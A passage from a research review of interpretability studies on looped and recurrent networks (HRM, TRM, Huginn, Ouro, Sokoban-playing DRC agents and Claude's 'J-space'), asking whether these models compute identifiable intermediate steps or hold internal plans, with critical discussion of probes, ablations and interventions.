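| TRM, mazes | 50 | 0.026 | 0.580 |
| TRM, Sudoku | 30 | 0.111 | 0.193 |
| TRM, ARC-AGI-1 | 30 | 0.314 | 0.754 |

The contrast was greatest for TRM on mazes, even though a single module updates both states. There, z_L scored 0.032, barely above the baseline. For HRM on Sudoku, the two states were almost equal, at 0.374 and 0.371. With 30 to 50 puzzles and one trained model per task, small gaps like this one are weak evidence of a difference.

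z_H can still have a wide influence over a longer period. When Miyanishi and Morimura followed TRM's disturbances from z_H in one cycle to z_H in another, locality fell to 0.039 on mazes and 0.434 on ARC-AGI-1. On Sudoku it hardly changed, at 0.210. They conclude that z_H writes locally within a cycle and that repeated cycles build these local changes into a larger structure. They also warn that a disturbance that has almost died out can look like one that has spread widely, so low scores need a check that some effect remains.

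A local update can be part of a global plan. Suppose z_H held the table of distances described earlier, with each cell storing its number of steps to the goal. A network could fill in this table by comparing each cell only with its neighbours, and the finished table would guide the solver from anywhere in the maze. The results are therefore evidence against a z_H that rearranges the whole plan at once, but not against every kind of planner.

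### What the locality score includes

The disturbed cell counts as one of its own neighbours. HRM's layers add their output to their input, so some of the disturbance stays in that cell even if no other cell responds. A high score therefore may not reflect any exchange between nearby cells. The same effect applies to both states and can't easily explain the large gap for TRM on mazes.

On Sudoku, the disturbed cell may account for nearly all of the locality. In a separate analysis, Miyanishi and Morimura left that cell out and sorted the remaining changes by whether the affected cells were in the same box, row or column as the disturbed one. Each group's share of the changes was close to that expected by chance. If about 30% of a change in HRM stayed in the disturbed cell and the rest spread evenly, the locality would be about 0.37, the value they measured. Leaving out the disturbed cell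 on the other tasks would be a simple and useful check.

The same analysis also gives little support to the idea that z_L is a worker that applies the rules. If a worker changed a digit, the change should mainly affect the cells that can't share that digit, but disturbances within z_L did not affect those cells more than others either.

A second measure of locality leads to the opposite conclusion for HRM. Miyanishi and Morimura calculated how strongly a very small change in each cell would affect itself and every other cell, and measured locality as the share of the influence on a cell that came from the cell itself. By this measure, z_L was more local than z_H on mazes (0.331 against 0.225) and Sudoku (0.289 against 0.205), as the planner-and-worker account predicts, but the two were almost equal on ARC-AGI-2. HRM's autoencoder features for mazes were also more local in z_L than in z_H.

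Miyanishi and Morimura give more weight to the noise experiments because these make changes of a realistic size. That is reasonable, but the two measures also use different definitions of "local", since one includes neighbouring cells and the other only the cell itself. For TRM on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, z_H was more local by both measures. The result for HRM depends on the measure, so it is uncertain whether its z_H is the more local state.

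### Giving HRM explicit subgoals

*When to Re-Plan* (Chadha, 2026) adds a planner to HRM instead of looking for one already there. Every *P* low-level updates, a new layer called the manager turns z_H into a subgoal, a direction *g* in a 512-dimensional space. The network adds a learned transformation of *g* to the input of each z_L update until the manager produces the next subgoal.

An extra term in the loss, the alignment loss, rewards z_L for moving in that direction:

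alignment loss = 1 − cos(Δz_L, *g*)

Here Δz_L is the total movement of z_L while the subgoal lasts. If *g* is (1, 0) and z_L moves by (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5 and the loss is 0.4.

Chadha trained this model on ARC puzzles with different values of *P*. The main results are training losses, which measure how well the network fitted its training puzzles rather than how well it solved new ones. The loss was 1.640 without subgoals, 1.674 with a new subgoal at every update, 1.638 with one every second update, and 1.544 with one every third. For longer periods, up to eight updates, it stayed between 1.544 and 1.590. Chadha concludes that subgoals help only if they persist.

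The improvement is less certain than these figures suggest. Over five runs with *P* = 3, the average loss was 1.595, with a standard deviation of 0.045. That average is about one standard deviation below the loss of the model without subgoals, for which Chadha reports only one value. On a separate collection of puzzles, subgoals lowered the loss from 2.316 to 2.308.

The comparison between periods also has a problem, because changing the period *P* changes the total weight of the alignment loss. Each segment in these experiments has four z_L updates, and Chadha's formula adds one alignment loss, with a weight of 0.05, for each subgoal period that fits fully within the segment.

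| *P* | Complete periods per segment | Total weight | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.674 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.638 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.544 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.544 to 1.590 |
| 5 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.544 to 1.590 |

Chadha also varied the weight of the alignment loss directly while keeping *P* at 4. A weight of 0.10 gave a loss of 1.636, almost the same as *P* = 2 in the table. Weights of 0.20 or more did worse than having no subgoals, as did *P* = 1. The apparent benefit of persistence could therefore come from the weight.

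z_H changes only at every second z_L update, so a manager that issues a subgoal at every update (*P* = 1) issues each one twice. z_L therefore receives subgoals that change equally often with *P* = 1 and *P* = 2. If the code follows the published formulas, the difference between these two runs can't come from how long a subgoal lasts.

Chadha tested whether the learned directions matter by replacing them with random ones, using a weight of 0.10 and a single random seed. The loss was 1.227 without subgoals. Learned directions raised it to 1.327, while random ones raised it only to 1.230. Chadha infers that the learned directions cause the effect, helping at a low weight and interfering at a high one. The experiment supports only the claim about interference, because it has no random control at the weight where subgoals seemed to help.

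Chadha did not examine what the subgoals represent, and lists an analysis of the states as future work. The manager could lower the alignment loss by learning to predict where z_L was about to go, so a low loss would not show that z_L follows the manager. A better test would insert a subgoal from another puzzle during a run and check whether z_L changes direction and whether the answer changes as the subgoal predicts.

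## Do looped networks with a single state compute identifiable intermediate steps?

A network without separate levels could still work through a problem in stages. If it repeats one computation on a single state, an early repetition might produce an intermediate result that a later one builds on. Researchers have looked for such intermediate results in looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times before answering.

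Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights, has two opening layers, a block of four repeated layers and two closing layers. If *x* is the text so far and *r* is the number of loops, it works like this:

*e* = opening(*x*)

*s*ₜ = block(*s*ₜ₋₁, *e*), for *t* = 1 to *r*

next word = closing(*s*ᵣ)

The starting state *s*₀ is random noise. The block receives *e* again at every loop, a design called input injection. Ouro, a language model whose smaller version has 1.4 billion weights, is simpler. It runs all its layers up to four times, without input injection or separate opening and closing layers.

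Suppose such a model has to calculate 2 × 3 + 1 and give only the answer. If it works in steps, 6 should become readable from the state in an early loop and 7 in a later one. Researchers call such a sequence a latent chain of thought. The model should also use the 6 to compute the answer, so replacing it with a 5 partway through should change the answer from 7 to 6.

### Huginn on short sums

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu and colleagues looked for this sequence in Huginn. They ran the model for 16 loops and decoded the state after every layer in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output weights directly to the state. The coda lens passes the state through Huginn's two closing layers first. Both rank all the words and digits the model could write next.

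Huginn solved only 19% of the problems, so Lu and colleagues tracked the rankings on 67 that it got right. The intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the first few loops. The final answer generally ranked higher, whereas a chain of thought would bring up the intermediate result first. On most problems the two swapped places around the sixth loop. The researchers suggest that Huginn might be re-evaluating its answer at that point, but they did not test this.

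The readings also depended heavily on the layer and the lens. At the fourth repeated layer's output, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits from the same state. At the first repeated layer, the logit lens produced mostly digits, and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". The fourth layer feeds both the next loop and the closing layers, which may be why its output is encoded differently. A researcher who tried only one lens on one layer could have concluded that Huginn's state contained no numbers.

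Extra loops didn't replace written steps. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Huginn's accuracy without written steps rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and did not improve with more. With written steps, it reached 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under flexible marking.

This is weak evidence against latent steps in general. Huginn could hardly do the task, and the sums it got right are so short that it may have memorised their answers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a chain could be too subtle or too distributed for their lenses to detect, and they leave activation patching to future work.

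### Small models that take about one step per loop

A better test needs a task that the model solves reliably and whose intermediate results are known. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) reports training small transformers from scratch on such a task. Each prompt lists the links of a ring of 16 nodes in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops. If the links include 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, four hops from node 3 lead to node 9. The training loss applied only to the output of the last loop, so it did not directly reward the model for representing the intermediate nodes 11, 6 and 2.

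Their main looped model had four layers and ran them eight times. Linear probes could read the nodes in the right order, at roughly one hop per loop. A model with eight layers and four loops took several hops per loop. A model with two layers and 16 loops took about one hop per loop in two of three training runs. In the third run, it reached the right answer, but probes never found most of the nodes along the way.

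Sesodia and colleagues also trained an ordinary 32-layer transformer, which does as many layer computations as the looped model but has separate weights for each layer. With the learning rate that suited the looped model, the looped model solved the task in all five runs and the ordinary one in none. At a lower rate, the ordinary model succeeded in four runs out of five. But on four-hop problems in the run they show, the ordinary model's intermediate nodes and answer all became readable only between layers 26 and 30. Reusing the same weights therefore seems to encourage orderly steps that the task doesn't require.

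To test whether the looped model used these states, the researchers copied in states from a prompt with the same ring but a different starting node. In two of three runs, copying after the second loop or later always produced the other prompt's answer. In the third run, only copying after the sixth loop or later always did.

The copied states may, however, have carried information about the donor prompt's ring as well as the current node. In a stricter test, the donor prompt had a different ring. If the copied state held only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along the links in its own prompt's ring, but it did so in only one of five runs.

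In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (2026), Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues came closer to isolating the intermediate value. They studied a small looped model that other researchers had trained to follow chains of facts stored in its weights. The prompt names a starting entity and a series of relations, and the model has to recall each fact in the chain.

Probes again found the intermediate entities in order. The researchers then replaced only the part of the state that encoded the current entity at a single prompt position. Inserting a different entity redirected the later entities and the final answer. When they inserted the same entity from a chain that had reached it by another relation but had the same remaining relations, the answer was unchanged in over 99.5% of cases. This part of the state therefore encodes which entity the model has reached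 and little that matters about how it got there. This is good evidence that, at least in this model, the variable is identifiable in the sense this report uses.

### When the task allows a shortcut

A model may skip a step because the task doesn't need it. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Training Horizon* with two kinds of small looped transformer, MR-Loop and DR-Loop. They trained both on final answers alone, using inputs of up to 12 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. MR-Loop receives the input again at each loop and runs one loop per input token. DR-Loop receives the input once, and its number of loops varies during training.

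On chains of relations between entities, both models developed readable intermediate steps. The logit lens decoded the correct intermediate entity at MR-Loop's answer position after every loop, even on inputs of 15 tokens. In DR-Loop, successive entities appeared at successive input positions. When the researchers replaced one of DR-Loop's intermediate states with one from a chain that started differently, the final answer changed as predicted in 73% of cases.

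Another task was arithmetic. At each step, the model had to multiply the current number by the next input, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *M*. Suppose *M* is 50 and the next multiplier is 10. If the current number is 3, the result is 31. If it is 8, the result is 81, which also leaves a remainder of 31. No later step depends on whether the number was 3 or 8, so the model can discard the difference. If *M* is 11, which is prime, different numbers stay different unless the multiplier is a multiple of 11.

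MR-Loop handled longer inputs correctly with *M* = 50, but its early intermediate numbers were only weakly readable, and the expected sequence became clear only near the end. With *M* = 11, much more of the sequence was readable. With the other two primes, 19 and 29, MR-Loop also had to keep every number distinct, but it failed on longer inputs. Tasks built from lookup tables showed a similar contrast between reversible tables and tables that merge different values.

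If a probe fails to find the number 3 or 8 in a state, the model may still hold the coarser value that the remaining steps need. For example, if the multiplier is 10, the remainder after dividing by 5 would be enough. Liang and colleagues did not report probes for these coarser values, which would show whether the model had compressed its steps or bypassed them.

They also found that a value can remain readable after the model can no longer use it. In DR-Loop, the logit lens still identified one entity correctly in 96.9% of cases after the state had passed through extra loops, but the model's score for the correct next entity had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a particular direction to the state restored the score to 0.698. The state evidently held both the entity and something that determined whether the next step could use it. A decoder trained to read only the entity would miss the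 second.

### How training affects when results appear

Massoli and colleagues also examined a simpler task, recalling single facts about invented people. They trained looped transformers to memorise details such as each person's birth city, then measured how much information about the answer they could read after each loop:

readable bits = log₂(number of possible answers) − decoder's loss in bits

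With 200 possible cities, log₂ 200 is 7.64. A decoder with a loss of 1.64 bits would therefore have found 6 bits of information.

When the training loss applied only to the last loop, the facts became readable gradually. In models with eight loops, the readable information reached 95% of its final value after about 3.8 loops for models that had memorised facts about 20,000 people, and after about 6.7 loops for those trained on 100,000. But when the researchers applied a loss after every loop and gave each loop its own output layer, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop in all eight configurations they tested. The facts hadn't needed several loops, so a result that becomes readable gradually is not necessarily the product of several reasoning steps.

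Intermediate losses also mattered in the ring task. When Sesodia and colleagues added them to their ordinary 32-layer transformer, it solved the task in two of five runs at the higher learning rate, and in both runs the intermediate nodes appeared in order.

A loss on the last loop alone can still train earlier loops if the gradient reaches them. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient for the shared weights is the sum of one contribution from each loop. A shortened gradient like HRM's leaves out the contributions of the earlier loops.

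Huginn's training backpropagates through only the last eight loops so, as in HRM, it doesn't directly reward earlier updates for producing something that later ones can use. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this and the random number of loops in training may help explain why Huginn shows so little sign of ordered steps. The random number of loops is unlikely to explain this by itself, since DR-Loop's training also used a random number and the network still formed ordered steps on chains of relations.

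### Minimal pairs and the language model Ouro

The small models had a known correct result at every step, but web text rarely provides one. A pretrained language model's state also contains traces of everything else in the prompt. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows that ordinary probes can mislead in both directions under these conditions.

Suppose a question begins "Maya has 30 stickers". An experimenter can make nine more versions, with the numbers 31 to 39, and leave every other word the same. Any difference between the model's states at the end of these prompts must come from that digit. Prompts that differ in a single token like this are called minimal pairs. Subtracting the average of the ten states from each state removes everything they share, such as the topic and the wording, and leaves the small effect of the digit.

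At the last token of the prompt, a probe trained on these differences read the digit from Ouro with 92% to 97% accuracy on questions it had not seen. A standard probe, which takes one prompt at a time, got 15% to 23%, where guessing would get 10%. Training it on 5,249 questions raised its accuracy only to 36%. The standard probe's low accuracy therefore didn't mean the digit was absent.

A successful probe can also be misleading. The minimal-pair probe could read an irrelevant colour word almost perfectly at the same position. If the state holds copies of two numbers, a probe for their sum may be computing the sum from those copies. To allow for this, Shalev Merin compares each probe with one that receives only the input digits, coded separately. The state is counted as holding the sum, rather than just copies of the digits, only if the probe on the state does better.

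The main test used problems of the form *a* + *b* − *c*. For example, Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13, so the answer is 47 and the unwritten intermediate result is 60. In a second version of each problem, someone takes *b* stickers from her instead, so the intermediate result is *a* − *b*. If Ouro computes the intermediate result, its state should reflect *a* + *b* in the first version and *a* − *b* in the second. The table shows how much of the variation in the state each intermediate result explained after Shalev Merin removed the effects of the input digits and the answer. The measurements come from just before Ouro writes the answer's last digit.

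| Operation in the problem | Explained by *a* + *b* | Explained by *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Subtraction | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The state does follow the operation, but the effect is very small and has a second explanation. Once Ouro has worked out the answer, 47, adding *c* back gives 47 + 13 = 60. A probe can't distinguish an intermediate result that led to the answer from a by-product of the answer. Shalev Merin found no sign of a running total before Ouro had read *c*, where a step-by-step calculation might be expected to leave one.

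Replacing the part of Ouro's state that encoded *a* + *b* changed the digit it wrote in about 4% of cases. Replacing the part that encoded the answer changed the digit in 91% of cases, and a random replacement did so in 0.3%. Shalev Merin considers it unresolved whether Ouro uses the intermediate result.

The same kind of test can detect a value that a pretrained model doesn't write out, when the signal is strong. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B, a language model without loops, for the capital of the country containing a given city. Replacing the country's representation at the city's name with another country's changed the answer to that other country's capital in 79% of cases. At the end of the prompt, the country could be read with at least 92% accuracy from the middle layers on, but replacing it there had no effect. The signal in Ouro is far weaker, so the small effect in that model can't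 rule out a real intermediate step.

When Ouro answers GSM8K problems without writing out its working, its accuracy rises from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four. Almost all of that gain comes at the second loop, which also improves Ouro's scores on tests that involve no arithmetic, so the gain doesn't establish whether the loops compute identifiable intermediate steps.

### What the loops of pretrained models have in common

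Another way to look for stages is to compare what the layers do in different loops. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) did this for Ouro, Huginn, Parcae, and a Llama model retrofitted with loops.

In ordinary language models, early layers tend to mix information between words, middle layers form representations that are useful for classifying text, and late layers refine the prediction of the next word. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models often go through a similar sequence in every loop. Huginn was a partial exception, because its layers mixed information differently from any ordinary model they knew of. The accuracy of linear probes for the answers to multiple-choice questions rose greatly over Huginn's first ten or so loops, then levelled off.

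This repetition makes it unlikely that these models reserve early loops for planning and later ones for carrying out the plan. They could still work step by step, because the same procedure can act on new content in each loop, as it does when the small models move around the ring.

The repetition also affects decoding. In Ouro's later loops, the logit lens became less accurate in the early layers and then recovered, because those layers convert the state from a predicted word back into another form. An intermediate result may therefore seem to disappear and return within a single loop, so researchers should compare the same layer across loops.

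In all the models except Ouro, each layer's output soon settled at a value that hardly changed from loop to loop. Different layers can settle at different values, so the state still moves through the same cycle in each loop. Once it has settled, further loops can't add new intermediate results. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), the paper that introduced Huginn, reports that states sometimes orbit instead when a prompt requires numerical reasoning, but Blayney and colleagues found that the vast majority of tokens settle.

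Input injection helps a state settle. In untrained 12-layer networks, every design that Blayney and colleagues tested was unstable without it, and most became stable with it. They also trained small language models that differed in how much of the state carried over between loops. With a carry-over factor of 0.25, the model's layers kept their usual roles for up to 128 loops, although training used at most 16. With a factor of 1, those roles drifted and the predictions got worse.

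### Do slow and fast processes appear without being built in?

A single state might still divide into slow and fast parts during training. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) report a similar pattern in a 12-layer language model they trained, in which layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7 each formed a separate loop. Inside a loop, the changes to the state became small within five to ten repetitions. The state moved much further between one loop and the next. They describe this as small refinements within loops and a slower drift across them.

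However, this only loosely resembles HRM's two states. The large changes occur where the model switches from one set of weights to another, so the design determines when they happen. Each loop also starts with fresh random noise, which may explain part of the change. The model has no slow component that persists while a fast one changes. Pappone and colleagues describe their evidence as observational, and it comes from a single model.

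Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, found a slow component within the recurrence itself. They examined HRM and the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), a puzzle solver that stops when its state stops changing. Near a solution, both models had an oscillating pattern that faded more slowly than the rest of the state and delayed the state from settling.

A state of two numbers shows how this can happen:

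*u* ← −0.9*u*

*v* ← 0.2*v* + *u*

Without *u*, *v* would shrink to about a ten-millionth of its original size in ten updates. But *v* can't settle until *u* does, and *u* changes sign at each update and still has 35% of its original size after ten.

Park and Rusch tested this by reducing or removing the slow oscillation once and then letting the networks continue normally. The change in how long the rest of the state took to settle closely matched their calculations. In FPRM, removing the oscillation near a solution made the state settle sooner and left the answer unchanged, but suppressing it persistently before the answer had stabilised worsened performance. A slow process can therefore arise without a separate slow module and contribute to performance. Park and Rusch did not decode what the oscillation represents, so it could be part of a search, a record of earlier attempts or something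 else unrelated to a plan.

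## Where have tests found a high-level state that steers behaviour?

The best evidence of internal plans comes from networks built without a separate planner and worker. The most closely studied one plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

### Three layers that run three times per move

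*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent's design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its layers are convolutional LSTMs, which keep a separate list of activations for every square of the board and update each square from its neighbours. The standard version stacks three layers with different weights and runs the whole stack three times before each move. Each run is called a tick, and the state carries over between ticks and between moves.

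No layer is slower than the others, and none is designed for planning. The agent has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure, and learns only from rewards. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels. The next best network, a large one without recurrence, solved 96%.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. One sign was that the agent solved considerably more levels with extra thinking time before its first move. Planning would explain this, but so might rules of thumb that take several ticks to apply.

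They also tried other arrangements of nine layer updates per move. One layer repeated nine times did worse than the standard version. Nine layers run once learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good. The single repeated layer had far fewer weights, so its worse result doesn't show that the agent needs levels.

### Reading the route square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC agent that they had trained on 8×8 boards with four boxes. They chose two variables to look for in each square:

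- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each variable can be up, down, left, right or never. The labels come from what the agent did in the rest of the game.

A linear probe given only a square's own 32 activations predicted both variables far more accurately than probes trained on the board. The network had therefore computed something that the probes could not easily extract from the board. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares hardly improved accuracy, so the information about a square is in that square's own activations. The probes were about equally accurate on all three layers, which suggests that the agent has no separate planning layer.

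The decoded directions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. In some examples, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans improve with time by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded directions matched the agent's later moves increasingly well as the ticks passed. Because the labels are the agent's own moves, the plan may have been getting better, or the agent may only have been settling on one.

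The plans also developed during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. Among checkpoints from the first 50 million training steps, those with more readable plans tended to solve more additional levels when given that time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that this benefit emerged within 70 million steps in a similar agent, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones.

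### Making the agent take the longer route

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent uses these variables. To make the agent represent a square as "never", for example, they added the probe's weights for that value, *w*, to the square's activations, *g*:

*g* ← *g* + *w*

The researchers designed 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction of movement to the first square of the long route. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

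| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often in most of these tests. This may be because the levels offer only two routes, so anything that puts the agent off the short one can send it down the other. Their success rate on the agent's path also had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across five sets of directions. The clearest result is therefore for the box's route in the third layer, where random directions hardly ever worked.

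In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the longer route, although they had marked only its first square. The agent evidently filled in the rest, as we would expect if it plans with these variables.

### Channels that carry the path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler way to read the plan in another DRC agent, trained on 10×10 boards. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. Many channels represent a single direction. For example, a high value in a "right" channel for boxes means that a box on that square will move right. The researchers identified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold future moves. The other 37 hold other information, such as the next action or the positions of targets, or follow no pattern the researchers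 could identify.

A state ablation avoided some of the problems with zeroing. It erased only what a channel had carried over from earlier, then let the network recompute the channel's value from the previous view of the board, which kept the values fairly normal. Ablating all the path channels this way lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while ablating the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Ablating 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

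The researchers also changed the channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% when they used probe directions. They conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The evidence is good for the agent's movements but weak for the boxes, where the gap between the two methods is small compared with the uncertainty.

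To explain how the plan forms, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that a layer applies around every square. Suppose a box stands a few squares to the left of a target:

1. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets by activating the "right" channel near each of them.
2. Other kernels extend the path one square at a time, to the right from the box and to the left from the target, until the two pieces meet.
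3. Kernels with smaller weights let the path turn, so it turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
4. An obstacle produces a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases the dead end.
5. If two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested predictions from this account. When they zeroed the kernels linking the "down" and "right" channels on a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. Multiplying the path-extending kernels by 1.4 helped the agent hold longer paths together and solve a 40×40 level. The researchers found similar kernels in four other networks they had trained separately.

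Training also produced separate channels for short-term and long-term moves, a split that nobody had designed. The short-term channels are accurate only up to about ten steps ahead, while the long-term channels predict moves further ahead than that. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later move until the first box has passed. The activation then shifts to a short-term channel.

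The plan is a map of individual moves, so it isn't abstract. But training rewarded the agent only for playing well, not for producing such a map, whereas HRM's training directly rewards a state that holds the answer.

### Lasting subgoals in a network without levels

A plan can also consist of larger units, such as "go to blue, then to red". Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for such units in networks trained to predict one action at a time. In their tasks, an agent has to visit coloured squares in a set order. It either moves around a simple grid or controls each joint of a simulated four-legged robot. The training data recorded what expert agents saw and did, but not which colours they were heading for.

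On the grid task, linear probes could read the expert's current subgoal from an ordinary transformer, and the probes' confidence rose as the expert's behaviour gave more evidence. The subgoal became easier to read up to the fourth of six layers and remained readable through the last layer.

The researchers then froze the network and trained one controller for each subgoal. A controller changes the activations *e* at one layer:

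*e* ← *e* + *Ue*

*U* is a table of weights that stays the same throughout a subgoal. Each training task on the grid had three subgoals. The test task had six, and none of its transitions from one subgoal to the next had occurred in training. The researchers got the network to solve such tasks with a high success rate by switching on the right controllers in the right order.

The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, even though probes could still decode the subgoal from the last layer. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into an action. If so, a change made near the end would come too late, and the layer where a probe works best may not be the best layer to intervene in.

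These controllers relied on the correct subgoal labels. To do without them, the researchers added a second network, called a metacontroller, that produces a code *z* and turns it into *U*:

*z*ₜ = *β*ₜ*z̃*ₜ + (1 − *β*ₜ)*z*ₜ₋₁

Here *z̃*ₜ is a proposed new code, and *β*ₜ sets how far the old code moves towards it. This is the same kind of averaging as in the single-state puzzle solver of Glass and colleagues, except that the rate changes over time. Training rewarded the metacontroller for helping to predict the expert's actions and penalised codes that carried a lot of information. In the robot examples, *β* stayed near 0 and jumped to about 1 almost exactly when the expert moved to a new subgoal.

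This division depended on what the frozen network had already learned. When the researchers trained the network and the metacontroller together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. Lasting codes also helped with learning new tasks. An agent that could keep a code for more than one step learned tasks that the original network completed by chance only about once in a million attempts. A version that had to choose a new code at every step failed to learn them within a million attempts.

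However, the metacontroller's gate was designed to let codes last, and during training the metacontroller had access to the whole recording, including the future. The experiments therefore show that the frozen network represents subgoals in a form that an outside controller can use, but not that the network keeps a lasting plan of its own.

### Hidden symbols in a known grammar

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) used data with a completely known hierarchy. An artificial grammar starts from a hidden symbol, expands it into two or three others, and expands each of these in the same way. After three rounds, the result is a sentence. Transformers had to predict the last token of each sentence from all the tokens before it.

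The sentences are ambiguous. If one ends in *a b c*, a single hidden symbol may have produced all three tokens, or one may have produced *b c* while *a* belongs to something else. Parley calculated the best possible loss at different levels of knowledge. With the grammar in the experiments, a predictor that sees only the neighbouring tokens has a loss of about:

ln 2 + 0.75 ln 2 ≈ 1.21

If it also uses the fact that the last three tokens belong together, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The transformers' loss levelled off close to the first value early in training, then fell in stages as they used more of the sentence.

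Linear probes tracked three of the hidden symbols, and each became readable at about the training stage that required it. In transformers with six and twelve layers, the most abstract of the three became readable around the middle layer, and probes for the last token kept improving through the second half of the layers. This pattern resembles the inside-outside algorithm, a standard parsing method that works up from the tokens to the hidden symbols and then passes information back down.

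Early training provides a useful control, because the same network processed the same sentences before the hidden symbols could be read from its activations. The falling loss also shows that the network came to use wider context. But Parley reports no interventions in the main text, so the network may use something that only correlates with the hidden symbols. The grammar would allow an unusually exact causal test, because researchers could replace one hidden symbol in the activations with another and calculate in advance how the probability of every possible last token should change.

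### A workspace inside a language model

In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once, while most of its work happens automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives planning a shopping trip as an example of the first kind and adjusting one's posture as an example of the second. The full study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports a similar division in the company's Claude models.

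The researchers started from the idea that a model should be able to put the contents of a workspace into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations *h* would affect the final layer at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

Combining *J* with the model's output weights gives one direction for each word or part of a word in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along a word's direction makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. Usually only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at a time. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can describe. This part accounts for at most 10% of the variation.

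One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the direction for "spider" was active, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. When the researchers swapped it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that also relied on an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

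The direction for "spider" might already have contained the answer, 8. To check, the researchers compared swapping the unspoken steps with swapping the answers. Swapping the steps took effect about 17% earlier in the network, so the model seems to use the unspoken step before it has computed the answer.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. They built a representation of each unspoken step without using *J*, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the step, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 10% to 15% of the representation's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space directions at their original values. So most of the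 effect of swapping the outside part depended on later layers writing the new concept back into the J-space.

Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. After the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers asked it for a famous author in that language, and it named Gabriel García Márquez. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo. But with the same replacement, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

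In a broader state ablation, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to produce next. The strongest version reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken step to near zero but had almost no effect on judging sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions. Translation and summaries got much worse. Performance on mathematics declined less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it then had less to hold in its activations.

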